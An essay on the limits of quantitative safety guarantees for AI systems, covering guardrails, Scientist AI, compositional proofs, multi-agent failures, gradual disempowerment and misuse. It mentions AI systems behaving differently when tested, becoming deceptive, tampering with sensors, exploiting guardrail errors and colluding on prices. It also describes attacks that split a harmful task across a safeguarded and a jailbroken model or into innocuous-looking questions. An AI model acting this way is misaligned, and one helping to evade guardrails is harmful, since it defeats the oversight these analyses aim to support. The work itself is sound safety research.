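# Harms outside a single AI system's quantitative safety guarantee

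## What a quantitative safety guarantee promises

A quantitative safety guarantee is a proof or calculated bound that states how likely an AI system is to break a written safety requirement, relative to a mathematical model of the world in which the system works. Approaches that aim to produce such guarantees are called guaranteed safe AI. Their goal comes from older branches of engineering, where the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must show that failures will be rare before anyone relies on the product. Each guarantee applies to one system. It does not stop people from misusing the system's correct answers or other developers from building AI agents without a guarantee, and competition may reward developers who skip the work of producing one.

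Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They begin with the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only on roads like those in the test. The estimate would no longer hold if human drivers started to behave more aggressively around such cars. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Bridge-building is a more hopeful comparison. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

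### The three components

*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes SAGEflex, a project that set out to let AI agents coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Great Britain's power grid. The underlying technique has succeeded elsewhere, but grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. Engineers would need three things to provide such a guarantee.

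A quantitative safety guarantee requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For an AI system that controls charging on a power grid, the model would contain equations linking charging decisions to power flows and supply frequency, along with probabilities for weather and equipment faults. The guarantee also requires a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of the frequency leaving the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz in the next hour stay below one in a million. A verifier then uses the world model to check whether the controller meets the specification, and issues the guarantee if it does.

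A verifier may not be able to check a neural network that runs a grid by direct proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann favours what engineers call certificates. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the state of the grid that behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number provably falls at every step, the grid must settle. Finding such a function for a large system is hard, so AI does the searching. Checking a candidate is much easier, and a small, trusted program can do it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the certificate.

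Definition 3.1 of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe system:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of caution.

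On the grid, the first criterion makes the "one in a million" a public choice as well as an engineering one. The third is the hardest to meet, because human behaviour affects electricity demand and no one has a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should then allow a whole set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should check the specification against every one. This is safe but costly, since a controller that must cope with anything households might do will hold a lot of power in reserve. The criterion also means that a broader specification needs a larger model. A model of electricity is enough for a rule about frequency, but a rule against harming anyone requires a model of everything the grid affects.

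Guarantees that meet the second criterion can differ greatly in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, level 6 is a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that the probability is zero. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but their definition also includes asymptotic guarantees, which show only that an estimate will approach the right answer as computation grows. An asymptotic guarantee alone does not limit the error after any particular amount of computation.

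### What the guarantee is conditional on

Every quantitative safety guarantee holds only for a particular system, specification, world model and period. If engineers retrain the grid controller, the old proof no longer applies to it. A controller with a valid proof about frequency may still overload a transformer if the specification omits transformers. If the world model leaves out a kind of storm, the proof does not cover what happens during one.

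A footnote in the same paper quantifies the last two conditions, the model and the time. Suppose engineers have proved that a controller meets its specification over n steps if the world model holds. Suppose also that at each step, if the model has held so far, it fails with probability at most e. The model then holds for all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n, so the controller meets its specification in the real world with at least that probability.

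If a model is right 99.9% of the time (e = 0.001), the assurance is 99% over 10 steps, about 90% over 100, and about 37% over 1,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the assurance at 99% over 1,000 steps, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

The 37% is a lower bound. A wrong model does not always lead to an accident, so the true chance of safe operation may be much higher, but the proof does not support a higher figure. Even 37% may be too high, because the multiplication is valid only if the error rate stays below e whatever happened at earlier steps. If engineers know only the error rate for each step considered separately, the bound they can claim is 1 − ne, which falls to zero at 1,000 steps.

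Dalrymple and colleagues propose certifying a system for a short period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods help because someone can correct the model between them. They do not in themselves reduce the risk over a year, because the small risks in each period still add up. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a backup when the two differ. The backup matters because switching off the controller of a moving car or a live power grid is itself dangerous. In Ammann's version, the certificate covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

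One objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the calculation can account for the model's uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right. More boldly, they also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need a good grasp of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist, perhaps inside the AI's own network. It does not show that people could obtain the model in a form they can audit, which the verifier requires.

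### Scientist AI

The grid controller's guarantee limits its actions. A second line of work tries to build a system that takes no actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by working out what those theories imply. If asked whether a drug will damage the liver, it would return a probability and the reasons for it.

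In the Scientist AI proposal, agency is a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be highly intelligent and have no affordances. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but have no goals and no means of acting. Its training rewards good explanations of a fixed body of data and never rewards effects on the world. A forecast can still help bring about the event it describes, as an election forecast might. To prevent this, operators can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence.

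Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for their system: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and checking the actions of other AI agents. Their safety claim rests on a mathematical argument that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with present systems, which some evidence suggests become more prone to deception as they grow. However, the hard guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in a limit that no real system reaches.

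### How a guardrail blocks an action

A guardrail is a filter that blocks an output when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The estimate is the difficulty, because nobody knows the true probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper bound on the true probability that a machine could compute.

One analogy is a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the evidence, and one of them is right, but no one knows which. A vote fails if the member with the right theory is in the minority. Deferring to the most pessimistic member is always safe, but it gives a veto even to members who are much less credible than the others. The solution is to defer to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

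In the mathematical version, the system starts with many theories and gives each a prior weight. As data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability its theory assigned to those data, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior weights. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail computes the probability of harm under each theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three theories remain and the threshold is 1%.

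| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| Third | 0.01 | 60% |

The weighted average is about 0.7%, so a guardrail using it would allow the action. The cautious rule instead picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. Here that is the third theory, and its estimate of 60% is above the threshold, so the guardrail rejects the action.

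Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the estimate from this cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the candidate theories are distinct and form a countable list, that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. It does not establish how much data is enough. The last assumption also fails for any agent that learns as it acts, because its choices change what it sees next.

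A second result drops that assumption. The guardrail keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all more plausible ones, then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. At α = 0.005, the guardrail keeps the third theory and rejects the action. Raising α to 0.05 removes the third theory, which lowers the highest estimate to 0.2%, so the guardrail allows the action. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm stays below the guardrail's estimate at all times.

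The guarantee depends mostly on that proviso. An α of 0.005 gives about 95% confidence if the true theory started with a weight of 0.1, but none if it started with 0.001. Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, and for a theory of the whole world it may be tiny. Choosing a very small α to be safe means keeping many far-fetched theories, any of which can block an action.

The paper's experiment shows the trade-off on a small scale. An agent played a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded whenever a payout passed a set limit, so seeking reward conflicted with staying alive. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls under each guardrail. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to one, it rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At high α, the guardrail also usually underestimated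 the danger of pulls whose true chance of an explosion was 50%. The agent began with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the rewards, so the theorem gave no assurance unless α was below about 0.001.

For comparison, they included a guardrail that knew the true probabilities. Even this guardrail allowed many deaths when the threshold was 10%. If every pull carries a 10% risk of death, the chance of dying within 25 pulls is about 93%. A limit on the risk of each action is therefore much weaker than the same limit on a whole deployment, because the risks accumulate, as they did when the grid controller's 99.9% fell to 37%.

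Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles. Exact posterior weights are intractable to compute for realistic problems, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Someone must also supply data that contain information about harm. As long as the sensors work properly, data alone cannot distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "the sensors recorded harm", and an agent that can tamper with the sensors could exploit this ambiguity.

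Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different worry, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted odds of a named harmful event by too much. They call a predictor dangerous if, over its whole deployment behind this guardrail, it adds more risk than a separate, system-level limit allows. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error. The other is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

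The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but the argument that both numbers are small is informal. To cause a serious harm that is difficult to bring about, a predictor would have to be wrong in a coordinated way across many questions, and such patterns of error should be rare. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it doesn't directly favor these patterns. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on training excluding every such reward, which Bengio and colleagues concede is hard to test from outside. They also measure danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail can work as designed and still miss it.

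### Who is doing this, and what they have certified

Two organisations lead the work. One is ARIA, a public agency that funds speculative research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs to the end of 2027. Its original goal was a gatekeeper, a workflow in which an AI agent acts only within limits that someone has verified. Oxford's grid project was one of nine that ARIA funded to test such methods. Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and the programme has turned towards verification tools and cybersecurity. ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing ones will continue to their scheduled end. Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. *‘We will be outcompeted’*, published by Mint in January 2026, reported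 his view that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that controlling the downsides was the next best thing.

LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that develops Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 profile. LawZero produced the 2026 safety case, which its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a mathematical framework for AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. Engineers could not yet build a system from it. The paper lists requirements for the step that converts raw text into data, separating "someone claimed this" from "this is true", but gives no finished algorithm.

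The clearest existing certificates are for ordinary software. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that in 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. That guarantee covers the library but not the AI that wrote it. Neither ARIA nor LawZero has yet presented a general-purpose AI system with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world.

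## Which harms the guarantee leaves out

Even if engineers produced such a guarantee and it was correct, people could still come to harm. The total probability of harm is the probability that the system breaks its specification and harm follows, plus the probability that harm occurs even though the system meets its specification. The guarantee limits only the first of these.

A harm is outside the guarantee if it can occur while the proof is valid, the world model is accurate and the system meets its specification. This excludes residual risk, which is already included in the bound. For example, a grid controller with a bound of one in a million per hour may still lose control of the frequency about once in a million hours.

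Harm that results from a faulty guarantee does not count as harm outside the guarantee either. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who got into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs relied on a model that wrongly assumed the hardware would behave as designed. A guarantee can also fail because the proof itself contains an error. Better engineering can fix both problems, but harm outside the guarantee would remain even if it fixed them completely.

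Such harm falls into four types, depending on who or what does it.

| Type | What happens | Example on the power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted harm | The certified system causes a harm that its specification does not mention | The controller holds the frequency steady but overloads a transformer |
| Misuse | People do harm with outputs that comply with the specification | A saboteur uses the controller's accurate forecasts to choose the worst hour for an attack |
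| Harm by other systems | A system that the guarantee does not cover does the harm | Another company's trading agent causes a shortage |
| Joint harm | Several compliant systems do harm in combination | Two controllers correct the same fault and together overcorrect |

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, and a single accident can belong to two types at once.

When a guarantee leaves out a harm, carelessness is seldom the only reason. "Harm" is vague, and reasonable people disagree about edge cases, so engineers usually specify something easier to measure, such as hours without electricity. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, a controller that minimises total outage hours might cut off the same small district every time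 supplies run short. It would meet its specification, and the people in that district may have had no say in what the specification measured.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

A specification can also leave harm out through the way it defines harm. In version 1.1 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, the predecessor of Ammann's 2026 plan, Dalrymple sketched a specification that sets an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. To check it, a verifier would in effect run the world model twice with the same weather, equipment faults and other unknowns, once with the controller acting and once with it doing nothing. An injury counts only if it appears in the first run and not in the second. Ammann's plan keeps the comparison with doing nothing.

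Without some comparison of this kind, every injury in a storm would count against the controller, and no controller could meet a strict bound. But the comparison also removes real harms from the count. In an example with invented numbers, 50 out of every 10,000 winter storms would cut off a hospital's power if the controller did nothing. Controller A prevents 40 of those outages and causes 2 new ones, so the hospital loses power 12 times. Controller B prevents none and causes none, so the hospital loses power 50 times. Only new outages count, so A is charged with 2 and B with 0. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the verifier rejects A and approves B.

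The guarantee does not cover a disaster that the system could have prevented but did not, so it still holds when one happens. Engineers can partly make up for this by specifying what the system should achieve as well as what it must avoid, and Dalrymple's thesis provides for specifications of task success alongside those for safety. A controller that ignores a failing power line would violate such a specification, but a medical chatbot that detects signs of an epidemic and does not report them would not, if none of its tasks involves reporting them.

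The comparison also excludes harm that another actor would have caused anyway. For example, a saboteur might be about to cut power to a district at six o'clock when the controller cuts it by mistake a minute earlier, and a patient on a ventilator dies. The patient would have died even if the controller had done nothing, so the comparison excludes the death.

The same exclusion matters more for AI models that answer questions. Suppose a poisoner asks two models for a recipe, and both provide it. If either model had done nothing, the victims would still have died, because the other model's answer was enough. Under this specification, neither model has harmed anyone. The specification therefore becomes weaker as the world around the system becomes more dangerous, because a model's answer does not count as harm when another model would have given the recipe anyway.

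Engineers could instead ask what would have happened if every model had refused, or whether the answer contributed to the deaths at all. Dalrymple offered the formula as an example and referred readers to work by Joseph Halpern and colleagues on how to quantify harm, so the gap is not a settled part of ARIA's approach. Any replacement would still have to define what counts as the system doing nothing. Once a grid depends on its controller, a controller that sends no commands causes a blackout, and almost any injury would have happened in a blackout too. Comparing the controller with the human operators it replaced would be much stricter, but this becomes harder to calculate as those operators retire and the grid changes.

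Dalrymple also narrowed the scope by wanting the programme's specifications, for as long as it ran, to concentrate on harm that comes "from within the system itself". This was a sensible place to begin for a project about grids and supply chains. It makes omitted harm the main focus of the work and leaves the other three types largely to other people.

### A refusal, and a second model

A certified system refuses to help someone design a weapon, and the person gets help from another model. The refusal is correct, and the harm that follows combines misuse with harm by another system. A stricter specification for the first system would not prevent this harm, because that system already refused.

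A harder case is one where the certified system contributes to the harm without doing anything that looks dangerous. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model with strong safeguards, Claude 3 Opus, with a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, whose safeguards an attacker had bypassed. The attacker gave the strong model the parts of the task that were difficult but looked innocent, and gave the weak model the parts that were easy but plainly harmful. When the goal was to produce vulnerable code, either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

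Although the experiment did not test a quantitative guarantee, since neither model had one, it does show what a guarantee would have to take into account. A comparison with doing nothing would attribute most of the harm to the strong model's answers, because the attack nearly always fails without them. But the verifier would reach this result only if the world model included the weak model and the attacker's plan for using it. If the world model covered only the conversation, it would contain just a series of harmless programming questions.

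### Two safe controllers on one grid

Certified systems can also interfere with one another when nobody intends harm. In another example with invented numbers, two battery controllers each measure the gap between the grid's frequency and 50 hertz, and at every step each pushes the frequency back by 1.2 times that gap. One controller acting alone overshoots a little, so a gap of 0.1 hertz becomes −0.02, then 0.004, and soon vanishes. Both acting together push the frequency back by 2.4 times the gap, so the same 0.1 hertz becomes −0.14, then 0.196, −0.274, 0.384 and −0.538. After five steps the frequency is outside the permitted band of half a hertz on either side of 50.

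Engineers guard against this with assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced. A component such as a controller is almost never safe in all surroundings, so its designers write down an assumption about what will reach it from outside and a guarantee about what it will send out. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce the check on each component to two conditions:

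1. If the component is in a safe state and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state is also safe.
2. If the component is in a safe state, its output satisfies the guarantee.

In the battery example, a state is safe if the gap is at most 0.5 hertz. A single controller turns a gap of 0.5 hertz into one of 0.1, so its assumption is that other devices push by at most 0.4. Its guarantee is that its own push is never larger than 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 hertz. Both controllers pass both checks, and the problem appears only when someone compares the two limits. Each controller may push by 0.6 hertz, but the other can tolerate only 0.4.

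Capucci and Myers prove that certified components form a certified whole if the wiring between them is also certified. To certify the wiring, engineers must show that the components' guarantees, together with any assumptions about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. The guarantees must also imply the guarantee for the whole. With a push of 1.2 times the gap, this check fails. If engineers reduce the push to 0.8 times the gap, each controller can still tolerate 0.4 hertz and now pushes by at most 0.4 hertz, so the check succeeds. The two controllers together then shrink any gap by 40% at each step. Adding a third identical controller would make the check fail, because the combined push would again be 2.4 times the gap.

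This partly answers a question that ARIA had left open. Researchers at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether safety proofs for components could yield a proof for the whole system, and whether the answer was related to rely/guarantee, a close relative of Pnueli's method. Capucci and Myers, whom ARIA funded, show that component proofs can yield a whole-system proof for one important class of requirements, namely that a system stay within a set of safe states. Their rule covers simple machines, machines with random behaviour and systems that follow differential equations, including some that rely on Lyapunov functions. They supply the algebra and leave practical tools to later work.

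Under this rule, a composite guarantee requires someone to know every component and connection, and to keep new devices out until the wiring check has been repeated. A grid operator can do this because it decides what connects to the grid, but no one has that power over all the AI agents that trade, write and negotiate on the internet.

The two controllers are also a hard case for the definition of "outside the guarantee". If the first controller's world model specified that no other device was present, the model was wrong and the guarantee itself failed. If the certificate instead listed "no outside push above 0.4 hertz" as an assumption, the certificate remains true and the harm is outside the guarantee. The physical accident is the same, but in the first case the engineers who built the model should have prevented it, while in the other that responsibility falls on whoever connected the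 second controller without checking the assumption.

### When many compliant agents interact

Hammond and colleagues study the same problem among AI agents that nobody deliberately connected. They distinguish three ways a group can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome worse than one they could all have accepted. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

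In a small experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in America, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. A third model described each traffic scene to both. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, typically by leaving the emergency vehicle no clear path, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Either convention is safe where everyone follows it, so a verifier that tested each model only among drivers who shared its convention would have found nothing wrong.

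The experiment used old models that could not consult each other, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable. Two agents that faithfully serve rival fishing companies can together deplete the fish stocks. A pricing agent whose specification forbids any message to competitors may still learn that they match every price cut, and stop cutting prices. More obedient agents would not help in either case, because the problem comes from the interests of the companies they serve.

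Many systems could also fail at the same moment. Suppose a thousand certified grid controllers each have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that two particular controllers fail in the same hour is at most one in a trillion. If they all depend on the same sensor network, the chance that all thousand fail together could be as high as one in a million. Every certificate is correct in both cases, but a grid that can absorb the loss of one controller may not survive the loss of all thousand.

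Hammond and colleagues list Dalrymple and colleagues' paper among the many works on AI safety that consider a single system. This criticism is only partly fair, because the paper's framework lets engineers treat a collection of machines as one system, and the paper discusses how to build a proof for the whole from proofs for its parts. The criticism does apply to any collection that has no owner to write its specification.

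### Gradual disempowerment

The largest harm of this kind would take years and might involve no accident. Kulveit and colleagues describe it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As AI systems become better than people at more kinds of work, companies replace employees and then managers. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, which makes it harder for people to organise against the change. Each development strengthens the others, until institutions no longer serve human interests and people can no longer correct them. This could happen even if every system did what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems cannot prevent it.

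The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the argument technologically deterministic. Kulveit and colleagues do include feedback between society and technology, but in their account it only makes matters worse. Jedlička replies that people interpret a new technology, form movements for and against it, and sometimes reverse its course, so a slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition is unlikely. But he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

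An online commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders, who own the automated companies, would lose their purchasing power. The commenter also asked why, if people were going hungry while the economy served machines, no politician would win an election by promising to stop it. The commenter conceded that these doubts were far from airtight, but the paper does leave a gap, because it explains why people would lose influence more clearly than why they would fail to use the influence they still had.

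Another objection is that well-aligned AI would be the remedy, since everyone could have a capable assistant to explain what was happening and negotiate on their behalf. One of the paper's authors answered this in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper. The author's example was several small states in an arms race, each with a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make binding threats first, or the states with weaker diplomats might reject any complicated treaty for fear of a trick. The author was unsure of the outcome and said it depends on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more intelligent together, a question nobody has good evidence on yet.

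These objections weaken the prediction that disempowerment will run to completion, since protest movements, elections and loyal diplomats may well stop it. They do much less to weaken the narrower claim that matters for quantitative guarantees, which is that certifying each system would not stop disempowerment, because each system could meet its specification throughout.

### Could a broader specification cover everything?

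A defender of the approach might reply that all these gaps come from narrow specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. They do not suggest that level 7 is close, but the question remains what such a specification would achieve if someone wrote it.

It would leave out no harms, but it would require a world model broad enough to predict every effect that people care about. It could also cover some misuse, to the extent that the world model predicts what people will do with an answer.

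The guarantee leaves out harm by other systems because it constrains only what the certified system does. Suppose that another developer's agent has a 2% chance of causing a disaster this year unless someone stops it. If a specification required the total chance of disaster to stay below 1%, a correct verifier would reject every design that leaves the other agent alone, however harmless that design is. To pass, a system would have to stop the other agent or make it much less dangerous. The specification would then require the system to control what others do, as well as limit its own actions. Dalrymple and colleagues write that technical solutions are not sufficient unless the whole world implements them, and they do not claim that better specifications remove this problem.

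A guarantee can cover joint harm where one body can write a specification for the entire group and certify the connections, as on the grid. Gradual disempowerment does not meet that condition. Suppose regulators required every AI system to leave human influence over the economy intact. One company's decision to automate its accounts department would change that influence too little to cross any sensible threshold, so a million such decisions could all pass. Comparing each decision with doing nothing makes the problem worse, because if the company held back, a competitor might take its customers and automate the same work. The measured effect of the company's decision would then be close to zero. An effective limit would have to apply to the total change, and someone would have to decide how much of it each company may cause.

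Ammann's plan treats this as a problem for institutions. Under the heading of stewardship, Ammann asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through which people keep them roughly in line with human interests. ARIA has assigned that question to social scientists, in a strand of the programme separate from the one that builds the verification tools.

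## Misuse of honest and correct outputs

Better answers make most failures of an AI system rarer, but they can make misuse worse. A saboteur gains more from an accurate forecast of the grid's weakest hour than from a poor one. The argument that honesty does not prevent misuse has three premises:

1. The system answers questions truthfully.
2. Some true answers would help a person do great harm.
3. Whether an answer is true does not depend on who asked for it.

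An honest system can help someone do great harm, even if its world model is accurate and every probability it gives is correct.

An honest system can decline to answer without lying, so honesty does not oblige it to help an attacker, but honesty is not a reason to refuse either. Deciding whether to refuse requires a separate judgement about what will happen if the system answers, which depends on who is asking. Refusals can also leak information. If a system answers nine similar questions and declines the tenth, the user learns that the tenth is the one that matters.

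The second premise is empirical, and AI companies dispute how far it holds. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that biosecurity experts who test chatbots for these companies told the *New York Times* that several chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. They rely on the same comparison with doing nothing that Dalrymple included in his sketch of a specification. Under that comparison, a chatbot adds no harm if the user could have found the answer in a library. Researchers can test this by giving some people AI and others only the internet.

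Bengio and colleagues accept the argument's conclusion. They intend Scientist AI to prevent accidental loss of control, and they write that preventing misuse will take further measures.

### Turning an answering system into an agent

A bad actor, perhaps with a military or economic motive, could get more than a single dangerous answer from Scientist AI. They could ask it what to do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Repeating this turns a system that only answers questions into an agent.

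In their account, agency depends on intelligence, goals and affordances. Scientist AI supplies the intelligence. The user supplies the goal by naming it in the question, and the affordances by acting on the reply or writing a short program that does so. For each available action a, the user asks for P(G | h, a), the probability of reaching the goal G given that action and the record h of events so far. The user takes the action with the highest probability, adds it and its result to h, and starts again. A goal-seeking agent could choose its actions by this same rule, but the system has only made honest predictions.

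Suppose a shop owner who wants a rival to close asks Scientist AI about three plans, and it puts the chance of success at 20% for cutting prices, 30% for opening longer hours, and 55% for spreading a false rumour about food poisoning. All three figures may be correct. The owner can read them and reject the third plan, but a program that always chooses the plan with the highest figure will spread the rumour. By automating the questions and the choice of plan, a user who intends no serious harm can therefore recreate the kind of agent that Scientist AI was supposed to replace, one that pursues a carelessly worded goal by whatever means work best. Bengio and colleagues warn that turning the system into an agent in this way, without proper safeguards in society, could lead to loss of human control.

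The features that keep Scientist AI free of goals do not prevent the conversion. Its training never rewards effects on the world, and that remains true while a user runs the loop. Operators can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system has no influence, but this only guards against self-fulfilling forecasts. The shop owner is asking about their own actions, so the answer is just as useful under that assumption. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to have no persistent recurrence, internal or external, but the user's record of events reintroduces it.

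The Scientist AI proposal includes three measures against misuse: guardrails built from Scientist AI itself, security around its use, and law. Of these, only the guardrails could bring misuse inside a quantitative guarantee.

### What a guardrail can do about misuse

A guardrail blocks an output if the estimated probability of harm is too high, and that harm can include a crime the user commits with the output. If the world model predicted what users would do with each answer, the guarantee could cover misuse.

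Dalrymple and colleagues show how demanding this is with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many different facts, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Scientist AI might make this easier, because its designers intend its stated probabilities to be its beliefs, but it would still have to predict what the user would do.

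Dalrymple and colleagues' method checks a system against a whole set of human behaviours. A power grid needs only extra reserve to pass, but when a question has both good and bad uses, the method can leave everyone without an answer. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. According to SFist, Hie said that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also create new toxins. If the set of users includes a determined attacker with a laboratory, a verifier probably couldn't show that such a tool is safe in that person's hands, so it would have to reject the tool for everyone. The set doesn't include probabilities, so the result is the same whether one user in ten is an attacker or one in ten million.

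Engineers could leave attackers out of the set. The tool might then pass, but the guarantee would again not cover misuse. They could also keep attackers in and assign them a probability. The table compares these choices for a single answer, again with invented numbers. In this example, an attacker who receives the answer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would not otherwise happen, and the guardrail blocks any answer with a risk above one in a million.

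| Assumption about users | Estimated risk of the answer | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any user may be an attacker | 2% | Block | Researchers lose the answer too |
| No user is an attacker | Zero | Allow | The guarantee does not cover attackers |
| One user in a million is an attacker | 2 in 100 million | Allow | A billion such answers lead to about 20 disasters |

Assigning a probability is impractical over many answers because their risks add up. To keep the chance of any disaster below 1% over a billion answers, the guardrail would have to limit the risk from each answer to about one in 100 billion. This answer would pass only if fewer than one user in two billion were an attacker, and nobody can estimate the share of attackers that precisely.

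Assuming that there are no attackers is easier to defend when someone enforces the assumption. A laboratory could check the identity of its staff and let nobody else use the system. The guarantee would then depend on the identity check, much as the guarantee for two battery controllers depended on nobody connecting a third. The guarantee would fail if someone stole a password or an employee was malicious.

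In some fields, engineers can avoid modelling users. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the molecules the system identifies may be. A physician and a poisoner would face the same limit, and the physician would still get the useful molecules below it. This works where the designed product is itself dangerous, but it helps much less with advice on technique, because an explanation of why an experiment failed may be equally useful to a vaccine laboratory and an attacker.

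Users can also divide a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. Suppose a guardrail allows any answer that raises the probability of a disaster by less than 0.1 percentage points. It might allow thirty answers that together raise the probability by nearly 3 points. To prevent this, the guardrail would need a record of the user's earlier questions, a way to recognise the same user under another name, and the answers that user had received from other AI systems. A developer can keep the record, but can see other systems' answers only if their developers share them.

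### How much AI helps novices

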